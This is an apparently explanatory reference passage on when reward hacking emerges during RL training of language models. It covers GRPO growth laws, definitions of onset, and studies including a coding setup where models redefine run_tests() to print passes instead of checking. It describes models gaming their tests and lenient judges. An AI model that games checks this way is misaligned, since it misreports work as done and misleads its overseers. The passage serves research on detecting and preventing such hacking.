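# Deciding when an exploit has emerged in a reinforcement learning run

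## How is reward hacking measured during training, and how does it grow?

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and an update makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want. Where it is flawed, the model can learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The share of attempts that exploit the flaw usually starts near zero and climbs over tens or hundreds of training steps, so the estimated start of hacking depends on how researchers count these attempts and on the shape of the climb.

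In *Steering RL Training*, a small coding experiment that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, the team trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The training program checks each solution by calling run_tests(), a function that holds the test cases. The prompt mentions only the function's name. The team deliberately left a loophole open. If the model's own code defines a run_tests() function, that version replaces the real one. A model can therefore get full marks for a wrong solution by writing a run_tests() that prints results instead of checking them.

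A *run* is one complete training of the model from a given starting point and random seed. A *rollout* is one attempt at one problem. The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, here the result of whichever version of run_tests() executes, while true success means passing LeetCode's full set of tests. The *exploit* is redefining run_tests(). The team counted a rollout as a *hack* only if its solution failed the real tests but passed the model's own. They put correct solutions that also redefined run_tests() in a separate category.

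Before training, 0.09% of the model's responses hacked or tried to. Training ran for 200 steps of 256 rollouts each. In every run with the loophole open and no countermeasure, hacking had emerged by about step 80 to 100. On held-out problems, the trained models hacked about 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem but also redefined the test function.

### The hack rate and its sampling error

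At every step of a run there is some probability p that a rollout is a hack. This is the *true hack rate*, and nobody observes it. What a training log contains is the *observed hack rate*: of the n rollouts sampled at that step, the share that a detector labelled as hacks. If the rollouts are independent and the labels are right, the number of hacks follows a binomial distribution, and the observed rate scatters around p with a standard error of

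√(p(1−p)/n).

With 256 rollouts, the standard error of the measured hack rate is 3.1 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, 1.9 points at 10% and 0.9 points at 2%. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

The usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors is unreliable when hacks are very rare. If the true hack rate p is 0.1%, the standard error for a batch of 256 is 0.2 percentage points, twice the rate itself, and about 77% of batches contain no hacks. For those batches, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a batch with no hacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2% at 95% confidence. The log of a run can therefore show no hacks for many steps while p grows tenfold.

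The independence assumption may also be wrong. The 256 rollouts in the coding experiment are 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, and a model may hack one problem far more readily than another. If two attempts at the same problem have a correlation of 0.1 in whether they hack, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5, and the standard error at a hack rate of 50% rises from 3.1 to 4.9 percentage points. The detector's mistakes add further error, which larger batches do not remove.

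### How the update makes a rare hack more common

*Steering RL Training* used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one GRPO iteration into four operations. First, the model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt. Second, a program scores them. Third, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's *advantage*. Fourth, the update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

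We can estimate how fast a hack spreads under this procedure with a simple model. The model is this reference's own simplification, but its components are published. It has only two behaviours, "hack", which always earns reward 1, and "other", which always earns 0. Its single adjustable number is the log-odds of hacking, z = ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the hacking rate. A rate of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and a rate of 0.1% to −6.9.

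Take very large groups first. The mean reward in a group is then p and its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the advantages that follow for any reward of 0 or 1:

hack: √((1−p)/p)  other: −√(p/(1−p))

When p is 0.1%, a hack has an advantage of about +32 and every other rollout has one of about −0.03. Each hack is therefore strongly reinforced, but hacks are rare, and the average push on z depends on both the size of the advantage and how often hacks occur.

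Raising z by a small amount changes the log-probability of a hack at the rate 1−p and that of any other rollout at the rate −p. Multiply each of these by the matching advantage and by how often the behaviour occurs. The product of frequency and advantage has the same size for both behaviours, √(p(1−p)), an identity that *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) also derives. The average push is therefore

√(p(1−p)) × (1−p) + √(p(1−p)) × p = √(p(1−p)).

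So the log-odds of hacking rise at a rate proportional to √(p(1−p)), which means the boost for rare hacks only partly offsets their rarity. The square root is 0.032 at p = 0.1% and 0.5 at p = 50%, about sixteen times as large.

The rate itself moves more unevenly still. A change in log-odds moves p by p(1−p) times as much, which makes the speed of p proportional to [p(1−p)]^(3/2). Rad and colleagues reach the same expression for the reverse process, in which wrong answers die out under an accurate scorer. The algebra is identical whichever of the two behaviours earns the reward. They also solve the equation, and the solution is simple once p is replaced by

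s(p) = (2p−1) / (2√(p(1−p))),

because s rises by the same amount at every step. It is 0 at a rate of 50%, negative below and positive above. For small p it is close to −1/(2√p), which gives a handy rule: under this law, a hack that is four times rarer at the start takes about twice as long to reach 50%.

### The same start and finish under two laws

The natural comparison is growth in which z rises by a constant amount per step, so each step multiplies the odds of hacking by the same factor. This gives the logistic curve, a symmetric S, which also describes the spread of a gene variant with a constant advantage over its rival. Rad and colleagues show that a different kind of policy update, which limits how far each step may move the probabilities, leads in the limit of small steps to the same family of equations, known in biology as replicator dynamics. With a fixed gap in advantage between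 two behaviours, these equations reduce to the logistic curve.

In this example, the hacking rate starts at 0.1% at step 0 and reaches 50% at step 100 under both laws, which is close to what the coding experiment showed. Under the logistic law, the log-odds rise from −6.9 to 0, gaining 0.069 per step, so the odds grow by about 7% per step. The rate reaches 2% (log-odds of −3.89) near step 44. Under the GRPO law, s rises from −15.8 to 0, and the rate reaches 2% (s = −3.43) only near step 78.

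| True hack rate | Logistic law | GRPO law, very large groups | GRPO law, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | step 33 | step 69 | step 88 |
| 2% | step 44 | step 78 | step 93 |
| 10% | step 68 | step 92 | step 98 |
| 50% | step 100 | step 100 | step 100 |
| 90% | step 132 | step 108 | step 102 |

On an ordinary chart, the run in the middle column shows no visible hacking for the first three quarters of training. At step 50 the true rate is 0.4%, or one hack per batch of 256. Between steps 92 and 108, it rises from 10% to 90%. The same smooth equation held throughout the run and s rose at an even pace, so nothing special happened at step 90, even though the chart makes it look as if the model discovered the exploit around then. A sudden-looking curve is therefore not evidence of a sudden event, at least not without a closer look at the low rates, where the event would have to show.

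The logistic run takes 64 steps to go from 10% to 90%. Both runs reach 0.1% and 50% at the same steps, so they would look identical in a study that recorded only those two points.

### Small groups, honest successes and failed attempts

The last column of the table needs explaining because real groups are not very large. When all rewards in a group are equal, there are no differences to standardise, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1−p)^G. With p at 0.1% and groups of 16, 98.4% of groups contain no hack and provide no training signal about hacking.

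*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the push from a group of G samples with k hacks is exactly √(k(G−k))/G. As groups grow, the average push approaches √(p(1−p)), where p is the hack rate. For groups of 16, the average is about 3% below this large-group value when the hack rate is 50%, but almost 90% below it when the rate is 0.1%. The gap is so large at 0.1% because a lone hack in a group of 16 can have an advantage of at most √15, or 3.9, while the large-group formula gives 32. When hacks are very rare, the average push therefore shrinks in proportion to p rather than √p, a result that *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) states for rare correct answers. This makes the early flat stretch even longer. With the same start and finish as before, averaging the exact push over all possible k gives a hack rate that reaches 2% near step 93 and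 10% near step 98.

These averages are most misleading during the flat stretch. At a hack rate of 0.1%, a batch of 256 contains a hack about once every four steps, so the early course of a run depends on a few chance events. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random fluctuation of gene frequencies in small populations. Two runs that differ only in their seed can leave the flat stretch at quite different times and then climb in a similar way.

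Some versions of GRPO also do not divide by the standard deviation. In the two-behaviour model, the log-odds then rise at a rate proportional to p(1−p), which again lengthens the slow start.

The model's least realistic assumption is that every other rollout earns nothing, since Qwen3-4B solves some LeetCode problems honestly. In the general form of Rad and colleagues' equation, which covers this case, the push towards hacking depends on the gap in reward between the two behaviours, divided by the overall spread of rewards. Honest success slows the growth of hacking because it narrows the gap and widens the spread. If honest attempts at a problem succeed 20% of the time, the push at p = 0.1% is about a sixteenth of what it would be on a problem that Qwen3-4B never solves. Hacking should therefore rise first on the problems that Qwen3-4B cannot solve. The rate for the whole batch averages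 over problems at different stages of this rise, so it should climb less abruptly than in the last column of the table.

Reward hacking need not grow steadily. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems with write access to the same kind of run_tests() function. Both models rewrote the tests in a large fraction of rollouts from the first step, but these attempts mostly failed because the models wrote real checks that their own solutions could not pass. The attempts became less frequent between about steps 10 and 25. The models then returned to rewriting the tests, this time successfully, by using print statements in place of checks, and this became the dominant behavior. The pattern held across five seeds for both models.

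In the two-behaviour model, the early rewrites belong to "other": they earned little, so training suppressed them. A different behaviour, with its own low starting rate, spread later. A log of *attempts* would show hacking from step 0, then a dip, while a log of *successful* hacks would show a late rise. Wu and Tang also varied how much honest reward was available. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, and capping the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update made hacking return earlier in both models. This agrees with the equation's prediction that honest success holds a hack back, although the weaker Llama model returned to hacking even on the easier problems.

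### Planted keywords

Experiments that vary the starting rate on purpose test the growth laws better than any single run. The AI company Prime Intellect published a set of these in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (May 2026). The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, for 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step, and added a bonus to the reward whenever a response contained a chosen word. The model received no hint of the bonus. The word stands in for an exploit and is trivial to detect, since it is either in the text or not.

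In one series of runs, the model had to write a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The researchers compared how often the untrained model used the word with how many training steps passed before the word appeared in 50% of stories. The third column below is inferred from the published percentages, all of which match whole numbers of occurrences in 640 stories.

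| Planted word | Rate before training | Equivalent count in 640 | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, as either law predicts. Prime Intellect describes the relation as log-linear above a baseline of about 1%, with each doubling of the baseline saving three to five steps, and as flattening below that. Copper and ocean appear to fit the flattening, since they took similar numbers of steps. Tuesday does not fit, because copper's baseline is only twice as high and copper took over 55 fewer steps.

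The GRPO law with large groups fits this somewhat better than the logistic law. If s rises at a constant pace, the number of steps each word needed, divided by the distance it had to cover in s, should be the same for every word. For the five words below 50%, this ratio ranges from 4.6 to 8.0 steps per unit (counting Tuesday's progress up to step 100). With log-odds in place of s, it ranges from 4.3 to 15.7. This favours a law with a long flat start, but only slightly, because the baselines are so uncertain. Tuesday's one occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, which includes the measured rates of copper and ocean, so Tuesday may have been far rarer than copper or no rarer at all. The update in these runs may also have differed from textbook GRPO.

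A second series used stories and short texts with formatting rules, and the planted word "silver". The researchers kept the word fixed and changed how the visible part of the task earned reward. Silver reached 50% after 38 steps when a response had to pass every check to score, which the model almost never managed. It took 47 steps when only the easiest check counted, which the model passed from the start, and 77 steps when seven checks gave partial credit and the model could make steady progress. The exploit and its bonus were the same in each setting, so a baseline rate alone cannot predict when a hack will emerge.

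Prime Intellect divides the growth of silver into three phases. In the baseline phase, the rate stays near zero. It then rises to about 50% in roughly 20 steps during a fast ramp. The third phase, "liftoff", begins when the rate crosses 50% and stays above it. In every run where the model hacked, the variance of the hidden reward within a group peaked within two steps of liftoff. At that peak, 34% to 58% of responses contained silver. Prime Intellect considers this peak in variance the mechanism behind the takeoff.

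The variance of the reward peaks at liftoff whatever drives the growth, because liftoff is defined as crossing 50%. A reward that is either present or absent has variance p(1−p), where p is the probability that it is present. This variance is largest at p = 50% and stays at or above about 90% of that maximum between 34% and 58%. The push on the log-odds is also strongest at 50%, but the peak gives no warning because half of the responses already contain the word by then. The three phases don't need separate causes either. In the middle column of the earlier table, which was computed from one unchanging equation, the rate stays below 2% for 78 steps, climbs to 50% in the next 22 and then levels off.

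The post's boldest claim is that there is "no rarity floor", meaning that any behaviour with a nonzero starting probability will eventually spread if it is rewarded. This follows from the equations if training is unlimited, because only a rate of exactly zero stays at zero. Actual runs, however, are short. One hundred steps of 128 rollouts make 12,800 attempts, and a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would appear at least once in only about 1.3% of such runs if nothing else raised its rate. The rarest word that Prime Intellect tested had a measured baseline some 1,600 times higher than that. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports a failure to elicit hacking by direct reinforcement learning on coding problems, chiefly with the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models. Rarity is only one possible explanation, but a run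 in which no hack is ever sampled looks the same as one in which the model would never hack.

The word "Tuesday" came close to falling on the other side of that line. When training stopped at step 100, it appeared in 47.7% of stories, and the rate was still rising. That is 61 stories in a batch of 128, with a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. If three more stories had contained the word, its entry in the table would have been 100.

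## What can "onset" mean?

For each planted word, Prime Intellect recorded the step at which half of the responses contained it. Other researchers use "onset" for other events, such as the first hack in the log, the step where hacks begin to outnumber correct answers, or the step where true performance starts to fall. In a single run, these events can be more than a hundred steps apart.

An invented run shows how much the onset step can vary with the definition. A model trains for 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step. Its true hack rate stays at 0.01% through step 40. After that, the log-odds of hacking rise by 0.1 per step, so the odds grow by about 10.5% per step. The model also improves at the real task. Correct solutions start at 12% of the rollouts that do not hack, and this share rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. Hacks and correct solutions earn the same reward, and all other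 rollouts earn nothing.

| Definition of onset | Question it answers | Step |
|---|---|---|
| First hack observed | When does the exploit first show up in the sample? | 28 (median) |
| Change in growth rate | When did hacking start to spread? | 40 |
| Peak of true performance | When does further training start to harm the intended task? | 102 |
| Rise of 5 points over step 0, at two evaluations in a row | When is the increase clearly more than a blip? | 110 |
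| First crossing of 10% | When does hacking stop being rare? | 111 |
| Hacks outnumber correct answers | When does the exploit become the main way to earn reward? | 118 |
| 25% or more, at two evaluations in a row | When is hacking both common and lasting? | 130 |
| First crossing of 50% (t50) | When does a typical rollout hack? | 133 |
| Steepest rise | When does behaviour change fastest? | 133 |

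These steps follow from the true rates, without sampling noise, except for the first sighting, which depends on chance. For the two rules that require consecutive evaluations, the assumed interval between evaluations is ten steps.

### The first hack and the size of the sample

The first observed hack is the earliest step at which the detector flags at least one rollout. This step matters to a team that wants to close the loophole, since one example is enough to reveal the loophole, but it is a poor estimate of when the model changed.

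If n is the number of rollouts examined per step and p₁, p₂ and so on are the true hack rates, the expected number of hacks seen by step t is

E(t) = n × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₜ).

For rare, independent hacks, the probability of having seen none is about e^(−E(t)). The chance of a sighting therefore passes one half when E(t) reaches 0.69. In the invented run, that step depends heavily on n:

| Rollouts examined per step | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
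|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median step of first hack | 69 | 61 | 49 | 28 | 14 | 7 |

The model is identical in every column. While the hack rate is flat, doubling n halves the wait for the first hack. Once the rate grows exponentially, doubling n shortens the wait by only about seven steps (ln 2 divided by the growth rate of 0.1 per step). The wait also varies widely by chance. With 256 rollouts per step, a quarter of identical runs would show a hack by step 12, and about a quarter would still have shown none by step 49.

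This calculation assumes that the extra rollouts are only examined. If the model also trains on them, it may change sooner. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a language model as the only judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a lone opening brace. For each type of worthless answer, they calculated the *exposure*, which is the expected number of rewarded hacks of that type per step at the start of training. They did this by multiplying the number of rollouts per step by the starting model's rate of producing that type and the judge's rate of accepting it. Each type that the model came to exploit had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before its onset, and the onset step was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure. Every run used a batch size of 256, so the study did not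 test the effect of batch size directly. But if an exploit needs a few hundred rewards to take hold, a larger training batch should supply them in fewer steps.

"At least one hack" measures used outside training depend on sampling in the same way. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) lets an agent play several games in a row with full memory of the earlier ones, and counts the sequence as hacked if any game contains a hack. If each game had an independent 5% chance of containing a hack, a sequence of ten would count as hacked about 40% of the time.

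Some researchers try to estimate the hack rate before any hack appears. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes fine-tuning a "donor model" on exploitative solutions and using it to write natural-looking openings that encourage exploits. EleutherAI thinks a precise estimate may be too ambitious, but hopes the trend in the estimates will be enough to predict when hacking emerges.

### Crossing a level, once or lastingly

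A threshold onset is the first step at which the observed hack rate Hₜ reaches a chosen level τ:

t_τ = min{t : Hₜ ≥ τ}.

A single batch can satisfy this rule by chance. At step 131 of the invented run, the true rate is 47%, and a batch of 256 has about a one-in-five chance of showing 50% or more. Many studies therefore require confirmation. Lyu and colleagues tested the model every ten steps on 200 outputs and required a rise of at least 5 percentage points over step 0 at two consecutive evaluations. They counted the first of the two as the onset. They measured the rise from step 0 so that the judge's initial errors would not count as hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) required a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations.

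Prime Intellect's "liftoff" is stricter, since the rate must cross 50% and stay above it. Nobody can confirm such an onset until the run is over, so it is unsuitable as a signal to stop training. Requiring two consecutive evaluations above the threshold delays detection by only one evaluation, but the rate could still fall later. In Wu and Tang's runs, for example, a rule that counts attempts could put the onset at the first step, before the dip.

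Researchers also need to decide whether onset refers to hacking in general or to one particular exploit. Lyu and colleagues gave each pattern its own onset. For six of their runs, they planted just two patterns in the starting model. In three of these runs, the second pattern had its onset 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end of training. A general hack rate would show only a single rise in each of those three runs, not the change of exploit.

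The onset can also depend on which answers are in the denominator. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a "hacked share" that rose from 56.2% before reinforcement learning to 97.8% afterwards. These figures match the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Before training, the verifier accepted 69.5% of answers and 30.5% of all answers were correct, so 39.0% of all answers were accepted but wrong. A 50% threshold would place the onset before training if applied to accepted answers, and during training if applied to all answers.

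### Comparing hacks with honest work

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) consider a model to be hacking at a given step if exploiting responses outnumber correct ones. In the invented run this happens at step 118, when 19.6% of rollouts hack and 19.1% are correct. The rule sets no fixed percentage, so the hack rate needed to meet it depends on how good the model is at the task. If 60% of the non-hacking rollouts were correct, hacks would not overtake them until step 127, at a hack rate of about 38%. The rule is therefore useful for asking which behaviour earns more of the reward, but awkward for comparing easy and hard problems, because the same hack rate can count as hacking on a hard problem but not on an easy one.

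Wong and colleagues add a second condition for runs that train against a monitor, a model that penalises suspected hacks. The trained model also counts as hacking if its share of correct answers falls below about 6%, half the untrained model's rate. They regard this collapse as a way of hacking the monitor. In the invented run, the second condition alone would not apply until step 145.

A related definition places onset at the point where the proxy reward and true performance diverge. This point can be identified from the gap between the two scores or from the peak in true performance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used both. In that study, a "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the labels for training a weaker proxy. The study located the peak by its KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how much the distribution of outputs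 has changed. An onset measured this way is a distance rather than a training step, and it is less sensitive to the learning rate than a step count would be.

In the invented run, the gap between proxy and true pass rates equals the hack rate, because hacks are the only rewarded failures, so a gap rule is equivalent to a threshold rule. In a real medical run described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), by contrast, a judge scored answers against lists of criteria. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points, so a rule that required a gap of 25 points would have fired before the gold score started to fall. A gap may also reflect a difference in scale. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The gap exists from the start,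 but both scores rank all answers identically, so optimising one also optimises the other.

The peak has the opposite weakness, because true reward may not have one. The same work lists four possible courses for true reward under stronger optimisation: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Even when there is a peak, it can be hard to locate. True performance in the invented run peaks at 21.2% at step 102, but it stays within 2.5 points of that maximum from step 67 to step 119, and one standard error for a batch of 256 is also about 2.5 points.

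Combining two criteria guards against some of these problems. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires both a reward gap and visible shortcut behaviour for onset, and checks these criteria over a grid of thresholds.

### The shape of the curve

Onset can also be defined as the step with the largest increase in the hack rate, Hₜ − Hₜ₋₁. This definition doesn't require choosing a level, but the curve's shape determines one. A logistic curve is steepest at half its final height. In the invented run that is 50%, so the steepest rise coincides with t50. If hacking levelled off at 65%, as it did in the main run of Beigi and colleagues, a logistic curve would be steepest near 33%.

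Onset can also mean a change in growth rate, which comes at the other end of the run. In the invented run, this happens at step 40, when the log-odds start to climb, and it is the only real change in the process. By then the expected number of hacks in the whole log is just one, so an analyst could only date the change afterwards, by applying changepoint methods to the later curve. The bend at step 40 is visible on a chart of log-odds but not on a chart of percentages.

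### SimHack: predicting t50

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) makes the most detailed use of a threshold onset. Its goal is to predict when hacking will become dominant under a given *recipe*. A recipe is everything about a run that is fixed in advance except the random seed: the starting model, the problems and their order, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. The paper defines onset as t50, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts count as hacks.

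The dataset has 325 runs over 33 recipes, with more than 19.3 million rollouts from Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and took about 9,000 GPU hours to produce. Most of the runs (305) use a loophole called Overwrite, the same run_tests() flaw as in *Steering RL Training*. The other 20 use Lazy, in which the prompt asks for minimalist code that passes the examples shown, and passing those examples is enough for full reward.

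The labelling rules differ sharply between the two. In Overwrite, a rollout is a hack in any of three cases:

- The solution fails the real tests but passes the model's own run_tests().
- The solution fails the real tests, and the model's run_tests() is harmful even if the solution does not pass it. This is an attempted hack.
- The solution passes the real tests, but the model's run_tests() is harmful.

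Under Deng and colleagues' rule, a run_tests() is harmful if it passes a placeholder that simply returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the real tests. The real tests typically include dozens of cases, so a correct solution with two or three sensible checks might count as a hack under the last condition. *Steering RL Training* counted such solutions separately from hacks. Including them would raise its reported hack rate from 79% to as much as 93%.

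In Lazy, a rollout is a hack only if it passes every example in the prompt and none of the other tests. A hard-coded answer that happens to pass one hidden test is classified as "other". A t50 of 120 in Lazy therefore means that half of the rollouts passed the examples and failed every other test, whereas the rollouts counted toward the same t50 in Overwrite include failed attempts and some working code.

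SimHack simulates training runs without running the language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else, with starting values taken from the untrained model's rollouts. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the recipe's scheduled problems, draws a random number of rollouts of each kind, and standardises their rewards within each group as GRPO does. It then updates the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the current batch, because rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The sizes of these effects come from fitting the simulator to step-by-step records of a few real runs.

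For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the small model under one recipe, then used it to predict onset in the larger model under eight recipes. They randomly split the ten real runs of each target recipe into two groups of five, and repeated the split 100 times. Each time, they treated one group's median onset as the true value and the other's as a competing prediction. SimHack's predicted median onset missed the true value by 11.3% on average, while the competing prediction missed it by 23.5%.

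The simulation beat real runs of the same recipe mostly because small groups are noisy. If the comparison used averages, the two groups of five would lie equally far from the average of all ten, on opposite sides. A predictor that always gave the ten-run average would then make exactly half the rival group's error of 23.5%, or about 11.8%. Medians do not follow this rule exactly, but SimHack's error is about what an excellent predictor would show when tested against only five noisy runs. The result reflects the unreliability of five-run medians as much as the quality of the simulator.

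SimHack also ranked the recipes by median onset better than the five real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. Its advantage almost disappeared for the 20th percentile of onset, where its loss was 7.9% against 8.3% for the real runs. This percentile reflects the runs that start hacking early, which matter most for choosing a safe stopping point.

The experiments also show that a higher hack rate before training does not necessarily lead to an earlier onset, and that more rollouts per problem can make onset earlier. Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new problem orders, which delayed onset in real training by 96.6% on average compared with four baseline orders. Accuracy without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms, but the team measured it before onset in each case. Some of the gain could come from the later onset, which allows more training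 without hacking before the measurement.

### Runs that never cross the line

Some runs end before half of their rollouts hack. Deng and colleagues assign these runs the last training step, T, as their onset. A run that reaches the 50% threshold at T therefore gets the same onset as one that would have reached it ten steps later or never.

How much this matters depends on the summary statistic. Suppose that ten runs last 200 steps, that six of them cross at steps 120, 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170, and that the other four do not cross. The median is 165, whatever later steps we assign to those four runs. The mean under the last-step convention is 167. If the runs lasted 400 steps and two of the four crossed at 220 and 300, the median would still be 165, but the mean would rise to 219. The medians and 20th percentiles that Deng and colleagues use are therefore well chosen, as long as enough runs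 cross. If most runs of a recipe do not cross, the median is T, and we know only that the typical onset is later than T.

In one of the eight target recipes, it appears that no run crossed 50%. This recipe uses a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the usual 7 × 10⁻⁵. Both SimHack and the five real runs have an error of exactly zero for it, at the median and at the 20th percentile. For the other seven recipes, the five-run medians miss by between 9% and 45%. If none of the ten runs crossed, every onset would equal T and the errors would automatically be zero. Ten independent runs are very unlikely to cross at the same step, and even one early crossing would normally shift the 20th percentile of its group. This explanation is inferred from the table of errors. The onset steps would show whether it is correct, and Deng and colleagues plan to release the run-level data.

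If the inference is right, a perfect score on this recipe shows that SimHack correctly predicted no onset within the training horizon. That is useful, but it is not a prediction of an onset step. Without this recipe, the average error rises from 11.3% to 12.9% for SimHack and from 23.5% to 26.9% for the five real runs, so the comparison hardly changes. The rank correlations are more sensitive to its removal. If the slow recipe ranked last in both the predicted and the observed order every time, they would fall from 0.85 to about 0.78 and from 0.67 to about 0.50.

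Reporting a run without a crossing as "later than T" avoids the problem. Prime Intellect did this for the word "Tuesday" and in a test of different system prompts on a 3-billion-parameter model. In that test, liftoff came at step 66 with no system prompt and at step 53 when the prompt said to avoid writing about metals. The run whose prompt permitted optimising for any scoring pattern "did not hack within 100 steps".

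Statisticians call such observations *censored*, and survival analysis can use them without assigning them an onset step. Lyu and colleagues fitted a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor changes the chance of onset at each step among runs that have not yet had one. A run with no onset counts as 300 steps without one. Of the 33 runs they analyzed, 21 had no onset, so the last-step convention would have put nearly two thirds of the runs at step 300. In the Cox model, each one-unit increase in log exposure multiplied the rate of onset by 10.5, with an interval from 5.1 to 58.8.

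"Later than T" still does not mean that the same run would cross if it continued. In Deng and colleagues' recipes, the learning rate decays along a cosine curve, so updates shrink towards the end of training. A run planned for 400 steps would have a higher learning rate at step 190 than one planned for 200. The planned length is therefore part of the recipe, and an onset beyond it would belong to a different run, whose schedule has not been specified.

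### An ability can appear before the behaviour

The definitions so far concern what the model does during training. Beigi and colleagues asked whether the model first acquires an underlying ability to recognise and exploit flaws in the scoring. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three known exploits, one of which returns an object that compares as equal to anything. They counted a rollout as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

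At each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), the researchers also asked the model about a fixed set of solutions. They asked whether each solution was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a mechanism by which it could pass without doing the task. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. Because the solutions stayed the same, a change in the grades reflected a change in the model rather than in the solutions it was writing at the time.

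| Event in the training of the 14B model | Approximate step |
|---|---|
| Judging correctness reaches its threshold | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept reaches its threshold | 47 |
| True performance peaks | 100 |
| Explaining the exploit reaches its threshold | 103 |
| All three abilities together reach 35% of fixed hacks | 124 |
| Hack rate reaches 25% at two evaluations in a row | 164 |

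Beigi and colleagues conclude that the ability to explain the exploit comes before hacking and can serve as an early warning. The table supports a weaker claim, that this ability comes before frequent hacking. The 40-step lead runs from 35% on one measure to 25% on a different one, so it would change with either threshold, although the researchers report the same ordering at nearby thresholds. Their illustrative trace also contains a hack at step 40, with reasoning that treats the trick as a correct solution. The model could therefore produce the exploit about 60 steps before it could usually explain it.

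True performance also peaks about 64 steps before sustained hacking begins, partly because of how a hack is defined. As training went on, more solutions passed the incomplete tests but only partly satisfied the complete ones. These solutions don't count toward the hack rate, but they widen the gap between proxy and true performance.

Better evidence for a separate ability is that ability scores predict later hacking. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, those with low ability scores had a hack rate of 5% twenty steps later, while those with high scores had a rate of 37%. But high scores may partly identify checkpoints that were already close to 5%, and a model at 4.9% is much further along the curve than one at 0.1%.

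The team also switched a hacking model to the complete tests around step 180. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, while its ability score barely changed. When the incomplete tests returned, sustained hacking reappeared in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The fast return is consistent with the ability having survived, as Beigi and colleagues say, but much of the speed may be due to the higher starting hack rate. Under the GRPO law for large groups, rising from 3% to 25% takes about a seventh as long as rising from 0.1% to 25%. If the original model hacked about once in a thousand attempts, that law alone would predict most of the observed 7.5-fold speedup.

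## How far does the onset move when the threshold changes?

Raising the threshold delays the onset by the time the run takes to climb from the old level to the new one. For a small change, the delay is roughly

shift in onset ≈ change in threshold / slope of the curve.

The steeper the rise in the hack rate, the less the onset moves when the threshold changes. If the hack rate rises by 2 percentage points per step, moving the threshold by one point moves the onset by half a step. If it rises by 0.1 points per step, the same change moves the onset by ten steps. On the growth curves worked out earlier, raising the threshold from 10% to 50% delays the onset by 32 steps under the logistic law and by only 2 under the GRPO law with groups of 16. If the curve levels off at 45%, the run has an onset at a threshold of 40% but none at 50%.

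Averaging several runs makes the curve shallower. Suppose five runs each jump from 0% to 100% hacking in a single step, at steps 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180. Their average crosses 10% at step 100 and 90% at step 180, so raising the threshold from 10% to 90% moves the onset of the averaged curve by 80 steps without moving the onset of any single run. Beigi and colleagues measured their 40-step warning on run-averaged curves, so part of it could come from runs that started hacking at different times.

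### A judge with a planted bias

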